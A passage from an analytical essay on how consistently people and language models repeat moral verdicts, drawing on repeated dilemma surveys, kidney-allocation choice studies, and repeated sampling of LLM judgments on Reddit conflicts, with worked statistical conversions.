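The explanation that matters most to philosophers is that people changed their minds for reasons. Such changes should usually last, which can be checked with the third wave. If a participant's rating is a fixed value plus fresh noise in each wave, a rating that noise pushed up in wave 2 will tend to fall back in wave 3, and regressing one shift on the other should give a slope of −0.5. If the participant's view changed for good, the expected slope is zero. Rehren found slopes of −0.39 for the dilemmas and −0.32 for Hatemi's questionnaire data. On this simple model, lasting changes account for about 22% of the variance in shifts on the dilemmas and 36% on the questionnaire, where the waves were much further apart.

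Rehren found that the odds of a reversal between waves 2 and 3 were 7.6 times as high for participants who had reversed between waves 1 and 2 as for those who had not. Given the overall rates, roughly four in ten of those who had reversed went back to their first verdict. Half would have gone back if each participant's probability of giving each verdict had stayed fixed, and none would have if every reversal had lasted. So some changes probably lasted, but most look like fluctuation around a fairly constant view.

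If reasons were behind the changes, people who are more willing to reconsider should have changed more often. Rehren gave participants a ten-item scale of actively open-minded thinking, which covers, for example, whether people should take account of evidence against their own conclusions. Scores did not predict reversals (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). According to the 2022 post, neither scores for enjoying mental effort nor scores for resisting tempting wrong answers to puzzles predicted who changed their ratings. Some participants said they had changed their mind about a scenario after thinking more or talking to someone, but they accounted for only a small share of the changes.

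Rehren notes that his tests could have supported the explanation that reasons drive the changes but could not rule it out, because a participant might change her mind for one reason and change it back a week later for another. He suggests a more direct test, in which participants read arguments against some of their own judgments between waves. If reasons drive the changes, those judgments should change more than the rest.

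### How much of it is measurement error

Participants may have changed their answers through careless clicking or loose use of the scale, without any change in their moral views. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong allow for this by drawing their conclusions only on the condition that measurement error does not explain the findings.

The reply deserves to be taken seriously. Each wave included a passage that read like another dilemma but ended by telling participants which answer to select, and Rehren excluded anyone who didn't select it. Of the 356 people who returned for the second wave after passing the first check, 68 (19%) failed the next one. Another 21 of the 262 who completed the third wave failed there, although they had already passed twice. Passing a check doesn't guarantee attention a week later, or even a minute later, so some of the 241 who remained must have skimmed a dilemma or two.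 As far as Rehren could tell, the questionnaire studies had no comparable checks.

Carelessness alone can't account for the pattern, however. Suppose that everyone has a fixed view but answers carelessly with probability c in each wave, and that a careless answer is equally likely to fall on either side. Two answers then disagree with probability

$$D = c - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

About 15% of all answers would have to be careless to produce the average reversal rate of 14%. But careless clicking should affect every dilemma about equally, and only 6% of participants reversed on Transplant, which limits the share of careless answers to about 6%. Even if the true reversal rate on Transplant were 10%, the top of its confidence interval, the limit would be about 11%. On the central estimate, carelessness explains about 6 of the 20 percentage points on Gas, and the rest has to come from something about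 the dilemma itself. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about choices between kidney patients, where participants changed their answers more often when they found the choice harder.

Loose use of the scale is harder to distinguish from real wavering. Someone who leans only slightly can cross from 3 to 5 with a small slip, and it is unclear whether to call this an error in recording her verdict or a sign that she hardly had one.

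Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, tried to determine whether people's moral answers vary because they respond imprecisely or because their values change. They gave students the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in a single session of about 25 minutes and analysed the answers of 66 of them. Students answered on a slider instead of numbered points so that they couldn't repeat remembered answers. If the variation came only from imprecise responding, they reasoned, a single random process should describe it. A model with two processes fitted better, one affecting answers about harm and fairness and the other affecting answers about loyalty, authority and purity. They conclude that moral values themselves vary from moment to moment.

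That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. The two-process model had only a modest advantage, and students might have used the slider differently for the two groups of statements for reasons unrelated to their values. The movements were also fairly small, and moving a slider from 70 to 64 doesn't change a verdict. Still, simple, uniform response noise doesn't describe the variation well, and the students didn't have a week in which to encounter new arguments.

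For some purposes, it doesn't matter why the answers change. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a method whose answers change unpredictably is unreliable even if the preferences behind them are stable. A researcher who wants to know whether a participant would push the man off the footbridge has the same problem whether the participant wavered or misread the question.

This inconsistency matters more to philosophers who treat verdicts on cases as evidence. Rehren argues that 10–20% of moral judgments are unreliable, and compares them to a box of 100 thermometers, 20 of them faulty. Nobody should trust a thermometer picked at random from the box without checking it. A similar need to check moral judgments would be awkward for moral intuitionists, who hold that some moral claims are justified without independent confirmation.

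The argument is weaker than it looks. When someone gives two incompatible verdicts, only one has to be wrong, so a reversal rate of 14% implies that at least 7% of verdicts are mistaken. The true figure could be far higher, since people can be consistently wrong, but retesting can't reveal that. We can also partly identify the unreliable verdicts, because reversals are concentrated on dilemmas such as Gas and are rare on Transplant. An intuitionist could therefore still trust the verdict on Transplant but not the one on Gas.

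Philosophers also disagree about how much error is tolerable. In a 2016 analysis of how wording affects moral judgments, Joanna Demaree-Cotton wrote that she might accept being wrong 20% of the time. Rehren replies that nobody would accept that error rate in science, where the stakes are often lower.

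## Kidney allocation choices repeated over two weeks

Rehren's participants judged each dilemma at most three times. Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people the same questions up to twenty times, so their study is the closest human counterpart to sampling a model repeatedly.

Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In Study One the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their child dependants, their drinking before diagnosis and their past serious crimes. In Study Two they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, expected weekly working hours after the operation and obesity. Each session contained 60 choices, and participants could complete up to ten sessions, five days a week for two weeks. Most pairs were random combinations of features, but six appeared in every session, once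 per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two.

To make the repeats hard to notice, the researchers randomly swapped the two patients between left and right and changed the order of the features. This only partly removes the effect of memory, because a participant who didn't recognise a pair could still remember a rule she had adopted earlier, such as favouring whoever had waited longer.

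The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but analysed only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 and 52. They also discarded any session in which a participant failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to someone whose life the transplant would shorten. The people who remained were probably more conscientious than those who dropped out, so the full samples might have answered less consistently.

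### Easy and hard pairs

Three of the repeated pairs in Study Two were meant to be uncontroversial. In one, both patients would gain ten years, but the first had waited seven years and was of normal weight, while the second had waited one year and was morbidly obese. Participants chose the first patient 99.5% of the time. The average modal share on these three pairs was between 99.0% and 99.6%.

In the controversial pairs, some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but had no dependants, had waited three years and was obese. Answers split almost evenly between the two, and individual participants were also much less consistent when asked again.

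| Years of life gained, A / B | Answers for A | Mean modal share (standard deviation) | Disagreement, same person | Disagreement, two different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 20 | 63.2% | 85.8% (14.1) | 21% | 47% |
| 10 / 20 | 52.9% | 86.4% (14.4) | 20% | 50% |
| 5 / 10 | 71.9% | 87.9% (14.5) | 18% | 40% |

The last two columns are conversions. A mean modal share alone gives only a range for the two-answer disagreement, but the standard deviation across participants narrows it to a single figure:

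$$\bar D = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot 2\left[m(1-m)-s^2\right]$$

Here m is the mean modal share, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of times each participant saw the pair. Subtracting s² accounts for differences between participants, some of whom nearly always made the same choice while others split their choices almost evenly. The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for the small-sample bias in modal shares. For the first pair in the table, m(1 − m) is 0.122 and s² is 0.020, so the bracket is 0.102. Doubling it and multiplying by 20/19 gives 0.21.

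This calculation assumes that everyone saw each pair 20 times. The 52 participants actually gave 5,544 answers to the six pairs, or about 18 each per pair, but using 18 changes the results by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The formula gives the average disagreement over all pairs of occasions, whether minutes or nearly two weeks apart, and does not assume that anyone's verdict probability stayed fixed.

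For each controversial pair, two answers from the same person disagreed a little less than half as often as two answers from different people, which corresponds to a test–retest correlation between 0.54 and 0.59 by the conversion for two-way verdicts. The disagreement rate was 1–2% on the uncontroversial pairs and averaged about 11% over all six pairs. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14% disagreement rate for sacrificial dilemmas falls between that average and the rate for the controversial pairs alone.

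Participants in Study One were more consistent, with modal shares of 95.3%, 93.9% and 89.7% on the three pairs intended to be controversial, although only the last pair really divided the sample.

Only 5 of the 52 participants in Study Two never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. This is a strict standard, since it required more than a hundred consistent answers. Even someone with a modal share of 99% on every pair would have had about a one-in-three chance of meeting it. The variation between participants is more informative, with modal shares on the controversial pairs ranging from 50% to 100%.

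### Carelessness, complexity and close calls

Careless clicking explains even less of the disagreement here than it did for the sacrificial dilemmas. Answers to the uncontroversial pairs disagreed only 1–2% of the time, so by the same reasoning at most about 1% of answers were careless. That would account for about one percentage point of the disagreement on the hard pairs. In Study Two, participants were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated pairs.

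Response times also give no sign that people changed their answers because they hurried. Leaving out answers that took less than three seconds barely changed the average modal share in Study Two, from 93.1% to 93.0%. On the controversial pairs, answers that departed from a participant's usual choice were slower, averaging 11.4 seconds against 10.0 for the usual choice on one pair, 13.7 against 9.1 on another and 12.4 against 9.1 on the third. This comparison pools everyone's answers, so the difference may arise partly because slower participants were also less consistent. Boerstler and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.16 between participants' average times and their modal shares in Study Two, and no significant correlation in Study One.

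Unlike the uncontroversial pairs, the three controversial pairs had features that favoured different patients. The number of differing features doesn't explain the changes, because one uncontroversial pair differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and still had a modal share of 99.0%.

To measure how close a choice was for a particular person, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers. It adds up the weighted features into a priority score for each patient and converts the gap between the scores into a probability:

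$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

This is the softmax formula for two options at temperature 1. When the scores are equal, each patient is chosen half the time and two answers disagree 50% of the time. With a gap of 1 between the scores, the leading patient is chosen 73% of the time and two answers disagree 39% of the time. With a gap of 2 the figures are 88% and 21%, close to those for the controversial pairs, and with a gap of 4 they are 98% and under 4%.

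Participants answered the controversial pairs more consistently when their own fitted scores for the two patients were further apart (r = 0.43). The association remained when the researchers adjusted for how consistent each participant was overall. However, some of it results from the fitting method, because the researchers fitted the weights to all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. A ten-to-ten split on a pair therefore pulls the two patients' fitted scores towards each other.

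Keswani and colleagues avoided this circularity in a larger study by fitting the weights only to pairs that did not repeat, and they found the same pattern. For each one-unit reduction in the gap between the scores, the modal share was 4.3 percentage points lower. The evidence that people are less consistent on close calls is therefore fairly strong, at least when they choose between kidney patients.

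It also fits with research on choices unrelated to morality. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, an experiment on risky choices, the researchers narrowed down the point where each subject was indifferent between two options and later repeated one of the last choices before that point. Subjects reversed their choice 29.2% of the time, and the researchers note that reversal rates of up to a third are common in such work. *Evidence or Confidence* pools data from several experiments on preferences and reports that people choose more slowly when they value the options similarly, and that their choices match their own ratings more closely when they feel confident.

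Some of the people who changed their answers may have had no preference. Boerstler and colleagues offered only the two patients, so an undecided participant still had to pick one. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) describes an experiment in which 62 people answered 15 kidney questions and could ask for a coin flip instead of choosing a patient. They asked for one in about 30% of their 930 votes. They cast 581 votes for the more popular patient and 74 for the less popular one. Another 60 people had to choose a patient every time, and their votes split 751 to 149.

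Only 17% of the forced votes went to the less popular patient, compared with the roughly 23% expected if undecided people had picked at random. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have asked for a coin flip chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. Undecided people's forced choices can therefore still give some information about which way people lean.

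### Fluctuation or a change of view

As with the questionnaire statements, the time between answers helps distinguish fluctuation from a changing view, because only a changing view should make answers differ more often as the time between them increases.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for a shift between sessions by fitting a separate statistical model to each session's choices and checking how often two sessions' models would pick the same patient. In Study Two, models from different sessions of the same participant agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 88.6% for an artificial participant that always followed a fixed rule. The researchers took the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

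That doesn't follow, because the artificial participant's answers have no noise. A person with fixed weights who answers close calls unpredictably would also produce different fitted models in different sessions, especially when each model is fitted to only 60 choices. A better baseline would be an artificial participant with fixed weights and realistic noise.

The researchers were also surprised that models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, only about six points less than models of the same person. But the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, so they had several times as much data as models fitted to single sessions. The extra data made them less noisy, so they would tend to agree more often, which makes people look less consistent with themselves than they are.

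Keswani and colleagues tried to separate noise from real change with many more people. They recruited 1,410 participants for five sessions of 60 choices, about 45 hours apart on average, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each patient now had eight features, including the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six pairs returned twice in every session, ranging from easy ones, where one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, to hard ones, where four favoured each. Participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, so two answers to the same pair would disagree at least that often.

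Answers were less stable on difficult pairs and among participants who spread weight over many features or took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. This is true if noise means something like careless clicking, which affects every question equally. But the Bradley–Terry formula predicts more changes on closely matched pairs even when a person's weights stay the same and each answer is a random draw. The link with difficulty therefore can't show that anyone changed their mind.

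The relation with time is better evidence of drift. When the researchers fitted a model to each session, as in the earlier study, agreement between a participant's models fell as the gap between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but random variation around fixed weights would not produce it. Some participants probably did change how they chose over the two weeks, though the weak correlation suggests that this explains only a small part of the differences between sessions.

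Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on two measures, the steadiness of their answers and the steadiness of their fitted models. Both were steady for 147 people and unsteady for 153. Another 49 had steady answers but unsteady models, and 55 had unsteady answers but steady models.

The participants with steady answers tended to concentrate on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have tired and fallen back on the one or two things they cared about most, or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making several hundred choices. The 55 people with unsteady answers but steady models most resemble respondents with fixed verdict probabilities. They kept using many features, which may have made many of the pairs close calls.

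Among the 153 participants who were unsteady on both measures, the weights on different features appeared to shift substantially. The researchers measured this with a running total of squared changes, which correlated at 0.74 with the number of sessions. But a running total of squares can only rise, even if the changes are only errors in estimating the weights. Such errors would also be larger for people whose answers are noisy, and the researchers acknowledge that these participants may simply answer more randomly.

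Interviews provide more direct evidence that some people reconsider. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of kidney choices by several of the same researchers, four participants changed their minds while explaining their reasoning about whether a feature was relevant. Two changed their minds about dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another came to treat working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Other participants wanted more information and said it might change their judgment. Asking people to explain themselves may prompt changes that clicking silently through 60 pairs would not.

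### Unstable answers as training labels

Participants' inconsistency in the kidney choices limits how accurate an AI system can be when its developers treat each answer as the correct label. A predictor that always gave each participant's usual verdict would still miss 12–14% of answers on the controversial pairs. The true rate is probably slightly higher, because small samples inflate modal shares.

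A predictor that copied one earlier answer would do worse, because it would be wrong whenever the two answers differ, which is about one time in five. A developer who asks each person once has only that one answer to copy, unless the system can learn from the person's answers to similar questions.

Learning from similar questions helps a good deal. If a person favours the patient who has waited longer in three quarters of similar pairs, a Bradley–Terry model can estimate that tendency from single answers to many different pairs. Random variation makes the estimate less precise but does not by itself bias it, provided the model describes the variation correctly. The model can then assign a 75% probability to the person choosing the patient who has waited longer, instead of treating that choice as a firm preference.

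In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) trained predictors on what appear to be the data from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies. Predictors fitted to individual participants were right 91–92% of the time on the first dataset and 89–90% on the second. Adding each participant's stability as an input to a predictor for the whole group changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, sometimes for the worse.

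These accuracies are consistent with the limit of about 87% on controversial pairs, because most of the test pairs were random combinations and many were presumably easy. A predictor that always gave each participant's usual verdict would get 7% of answers wrong, on average, across the six repeated pairs in Study Two. If the random pairs were about equally hard, most of the 10–11% error on the second dataset would come from variation in participants' own answers, and no predictor could avoid it.

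Keswani and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each participant. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since inconsistent answers are harder to predict. But for the unsteady group, the error also grew with the number of choices made since training, for three of the four training sessions. Fixed verdict probabilities would not cause this growth, so it is another sign of drift.

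Similar problems arise with the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to write replies that the second scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these judgments do not express real preferences. They accept that someone who picks one reply 75% of the time may have a weak preference worth training on, but they worry about answers that reflect no preference or that depend on wording or order. In one dataset, the same person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

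Ghafouri and colleagues also studied ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. The consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher, so the inconsistent answers did not simply cancel out.

The remaining raters were not necessarily more accurate. Raters who score nearly every request close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Removing inconsistent raters could also remove lenient people with genuine views. In the kidney studies, the same filter would favour participants who decide by one or two features over those who try to weigh everything.

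Keswani and colleagues ask which answers an AI system should follow when a person's choices change. If participants simplified their choices because they were tired, a developer should give more weight to the early sessions. If they had worked out what they cared about, the later sessions are a better guide. If the changes are random, it makes sense to average over all the sessions. The researchers doubt that choices alone can show which explanation applies to a given person. They suggest also collecting people's reasons and, in some cases, showing participants their own inconsistent answers.

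## Everyday conflicts from Reddit judged repeatedly by four models

The kidney studies asked a modest number of people the same few questions many times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead asked four language models about thousands of everyday quarrels, a few times each. They collected 2,939 posts published in the first three months of 2025 on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers who was in the wrong. The posts cover matters such as an unwelcome gift, a driving dispute or a mother-in-law's car expenses.

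The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek V3. Their makers have since released several newer generations. For each post, the model had to choose one of five verdicts about who was at fault and explain the choice in a paragraph.

The models gave the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not influence it, and the probability of a verdict was close to the next-token probability of its label. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva set the temperature to 0.4. Two labels that would get 70% and 30% at temperature 1 get 89% and 11% at 0.4, so all the figures below come from sampling with fairly little randomness.

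### Three runs on every post and fifteen on some

Each model judged every post three times, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted how often the three verdicts were not all the same. Each model also judged 200 of the posts fifteen times, which gave enough verdicts per post to calculate a normalised entropy over the five categories.

| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Two-answer disagreement | Mean normalised entropy (200 posts) | Disagreement implied by the entropy |
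|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 0.043 | 2.6–5.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 4.1% | 0.055 | 3.5–6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 6.5% | 0.093 | 6.6–10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.9% | 0.157 | 13–18% |

The third column is two thirds of the second, ignoring any three-way splits. With nearly three thousand posts, each converted figure has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, so the models really did differ in consistency on this collection.

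The last column gives a range because mean entropy doesn't show how a model's inconsistency is distributed across posts. GPT-4.1's mean of 0.043 could come from one stray verdict in fifteen on 28% of the posts, or from an even split between two verdicts on 10% of them. The low end of each range applies if the model was equally inconsistent on every post, and the high end applies if it was evenly split between two verdicts on some posts and completely consistent on the rest.

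Some quarrels are harder to judge than others, so the true figures should be well above the low end of the range. Yet the three-run figures are near the low end for three of the models and clearly below it for DeepSeek V3. Chance could explain some of this, because 200 posts is a small sample. Posts on which a model used three or more verdicts could also explain some of it, since the same entropy then implies less disagreement. But the simplest explanation is that the 200 posts were harder than average. The three-run figures summarize the whole collection better because they cover all of it, though for DeepSeek V3 the choice of posts may have made a difference of several percentage points.

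Some of the disagreement is about how to share the blame, not whether the narrator deserves any. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva classified 78 verdict changes between repeated runs of unedited posts. In 43 of them, the model did not change its answer on whether the narrator was at fault. For example, it switched from blaming the narrator alone to blaming everyone. In the other 35 it did, with 15 changes towards blaming the narrator and 20 towards clearing them. If that proportion holds for every model, two answers on whether the narrator is at fault would differ only about 1% to 4% of the time. This is a rough estimate from a small number of changes, but it is a fairer comparison with people's answers to two-way questions.

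A model's verdicts can be repeatable and still differ from those of other models. On average, two models gave different verdicts on the same post 29% of the time, several times as often as any one model disagreed with itself.

### Entropy as a predictor of verdict flips

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also rewrote each post in eleven ways and had each model judge each version once. Three were surface edits, which removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. Two retold the story from a different point of view. The other six added a cue about who was to blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". They counted a flip when the verdict on a rewritten post differed from the model's usual verdict on the original. Across all eleven rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts flipped.

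The flip rate depended heavily on the original verdict. Verdicts against the other party flipped 9% of the time, and verdicts against the narrator flipped 30% of the time. Verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault flipped about half the time.

One narrator asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for tea. She had often suffered severe anxiety after drinking caffeine, and she felt judged when he tried to change her mind. Three of the four models originally found no one at fault. After one edit replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four found him at fault. Across all edits to this post, 26 of a possible 44 verdicts changed, 24 of them on whether he was at fault.

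If such posts are close calls, a model's verdicts should also vary when it judges the unedited posts repeatedly. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated each post's entropy from runs 2 to 15 and measured flips against the verdict in run 1. If run 1 had been included in the entropy, a stray verdict there would have raised the entropy and also made most of the edited versions look like flips. The correlation between a post's entropy and its flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The curves they fitted for each model predict flips in 15–25% of edited versions at an entropy of 0.05 and in 35–55% at 0.4.

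Part of this relationship would appear even if the edits had no effect. Suppose a model gives one verdict 65% of the time and another 35%, an entropy of about 0.4. A fresh verdict on the identical text would differ from run 1 about 45% of the time, so random variation alone could produce nearly all the flips that the curves predict for such a post. If the model spread its answers over all five verdicts with the same entropy, that rate could be as low as 28%, which would leave more of the flips for the edits to explain. Splitting the runs prevents one stray verdict from counting in both measures, but random variation still contributes to the relationship.

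The posts with steady verdicts are more informative, because at an entropy of 0.05 random variation would produce flips only 2–3% of the time, far below the predicted 15–25%. The edits must therefore have changed many verdicts that looked almost settled under repeated sampling. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since an added admission like "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator. Low entropy is good evidence that a model will repeat its verdict on the same text, but much weaker evidence that it will do so when the same quarrel is told differently.

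Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a clearer account of why close calls are easier to tip. He gave ten newer models twenty moral dilemmas in many logically equivalent forms. He first estimated each model's leaning θ on each dilemma from numerical ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, and then fitted its yes-or-no answers with

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

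Here P is the probability of endorsing the option with the better consequences, m is the push from the form of the question, and s sets how gradually P rises as the model's leaning toward that option grows. Suppose m and s are both 0.1. If the model has no leaning, P is 73% when the form pushes toward that option and 27% when it pushes away from it. With a leaning of 0.5, the same two pushes give 99.8% and 98.2%, so hardly any verdicts change. Huang likewise found that the models' answers differed greatly between forms on dilemmas near a tie and hardly at all where the models leaned strongly one way.

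He takes this as a warning that an easily swayed model will look robust if the researcher asks it mostly questions that are easy for it. The warning also applies to the Reddit figures. More than half of the original verdicts on the posts blamed the other party, and this category was by far the most stable, so easy posts may have raised the averages considerably.

The link between uncertainty and sensitivity to wording also appears outside moral questions. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave eight models forced choices between two values and reworded each scenario. The models' choices varied most when the two values were close in meaning, such as security and universalism, and hardly at all when they were distant, such as hedonism and universalism. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studied models that answer questions about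 medical images, measuring entropy from a single pass through the model. When an answer that flipped under rewording was paired at random with one that did not, the flipped answer had the higher entropy 82% of the time.

### Whether small edits do more than repetition

Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat these edits as little more than textual noise because that rate falls within the models' "noise floor" of 4–13%. But the noise floor is the rate of disagreement across three runs, which is the wrong comparison for the flip rate.

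The flip measure compares one new verdict with the majority of three earlier ones, so a single stray answer among those three does not change the result. The three-run measure counts that stray answer as a disagreement, so it gives a higher figure than the flip measure would, even for unedited text.

The size of the gap is easy to calculate for two possible verdicts. Let p be the probability of the rarer one. It wins a majority of three with probability 3p² − 2p³. If it doesn't win, a new verdict differs from the majority with probability p, and if it does win, with probability 1 − p. The expected flip rate with no edit at all is therefore

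$$q = p + (3p^2 - 2p^3)(1-2p)$$

while three runs fail to agree with probability 3p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, the expected flip rate is 12% and the three-run disagreement is 27%. The first is about one third of the second when stray verdicts are rare, and two thirds when the model is evenly divided. A fair baseline for each model therefore lies between one third and two thirds of the published noise floor.

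| Model | Flips after surface edits | Published noise floor | Flips expected without any edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Average | 7.5% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.6% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped verdicts more often than even the published noise floor would explain, which the pooled range of 4–13% obscures. With the fairer baseline, Qwen2.5-72B also exceeds its noise, though perhaps only by a percentage point. Only DeepSeek V3's flips could be due entirely to noise. On average, surface edits seem to have changed 2–5% of verdicts beyond those that repetition alone would have changed.

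This excess is small, and wording may not be responsible for all of it. A language model wrote the edits, and an edit that accidentally dropped a relevant detail could change a verdict for a good reason. When two people checked 100 edited posts of all kinds, one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, though both found the central conflict intact in every post.

The flips were also concentrated on particular posts. Each post had twelve verdicts after surface edits, three from each model. If flips were equally likely on every post, about 39% of posts would have had none, but 59% did. Either random variation or sensitivity to wording could produce this concentration, since both are greatest on close calls.

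The correction doesn't affect the study's larger finding about point of view. Retelling a post in the third person or in neutral first-person language flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than any of these baselines.

A better design would judge the original and edited posts many times each and compare their verdict probabilities. Otherwise, the noise baseline should at least use the same calculation as the flip rate, with an unedited post in place of the edited one. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' work, includes this kind of matched comparison, between agreement across reworded prompts and agreement across repeated runs of the identical prompt.

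### Repeated sampling in later studies

Later studies of moral verdicts are smaller or use different kinds of answers, so none directly updates the Reddit figures. The closest comparison is a three-run check in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026). Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed their binary verdict between runs on 0 to 7 of 100 scenarios, which means two answers to the same scenario would differ at most about 5% of the time.

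Huang's models answered much less consistently, but they gave ratings from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, so a model could move by a point without changing its verdict. He repeated many of his rating questions up to eight times at temperature 1, and all the ratings were identical for only 40% of the combinations of dilemma and question form. The figure ranged from 9.5% to 78.5% depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Repeating a question also changed the ratings much less than changing its form did. In the median configuration, repetition accounted for 9.8% of the variance between forms.

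His fitted curves show how much models with the same slight preference can differ in decisiveness at the same temperature. The fitted values of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. If two models both leaned slightly towards the same option (θ = 0.2), with no effect from the wording, the model with s = 0.03 would choose that option 99.9% of the time, and two of its answers would almost never differ. The model with s = 0.95 would choose it 55% of the time, and two of its answers would differ 49% of the time. These values of s are the extremes, and the fits are less certain for some models than others.

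Rating scales also make models look inconsistent in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare. Nineteen model configurations answered each question ten times under each condition, on scales of five or seven points. The median configuration gave its most common rating 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question. Two of its ratings would therefore differ at least 16% of the time on the question with the most consistent ratings and at least 37% of the time on the question with the least consistent. Here too, many of those differences would not change the verdict.

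*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) reports the largest set of figures for two-way choices with many repetitions. Ng and Kasneci asked four models which of two parties a robot should help first, for example whether a tutoring robot should help five failing students or two. They varied the scenario, the country and language, and the style of prompt, and ran each of the resulting 576 conditions 100 times at temperature 0.7. In 302 conditions, all 100 answers were the same.

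A hundred identical answers are much stronger evidence of a fixed verdict than three or fifteen, because they imply, with 95% confidence, that the model would give the other answer less than about 3% of the time. A little over half of the conditions therefore had a practically fixed verdict, even though Ng and Kasneci designed the scenarios so that neither party's need clearly outweighed the other's. The models they tested, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are about as old as those in the Reddit study, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

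The footbridge dilemma has produced some of the least stable verdicts. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) sampled each version of the question 100 times from four OpenAI models. On the versions that described the scenario, the models that reason before answering gave the utilitarian verdict 43–71% of the time. If all other replies are counted as one category, two answers from the same model would differ 41–50% of the time, many times the average for any model on the Reddit posts. The models that answer without reasoning first never gave the utilitarian verdict on any version. Because the same dilemma can divide one model's verdicts and not another's, researchers can't identify close calls from the text of a dilemma alone.

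## What changing the temperature and the seed does to verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled verdicts on the Reddit posts at temperature 0.4, Ng and Kasneci used 0.7 for the robot choices, and Huang used 1 for his dilemmas. These figures are hard to compare without knowing what temperature does, because a model whose answers differ 9% of the time at 0.4 might give different answers far more often at 1. When a single token determines the verdict, the effect of temperature can be calculated exactly from the softmax formula.

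### The odds rule

Suppose a model answers the footbridge question with one of two labels, "should not" or "should", whose raw scores are z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>. Both probabilities have the same denominator in the softmax formula, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$\frac{p_1(T)}{p_2(T)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{z_1-z_2}{T}\right) = \left(\frac{p_1(1)}{p_2(1)}\right)^{1/T}$$

This ratio is the odds of "should not". Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds to the power 1/T.

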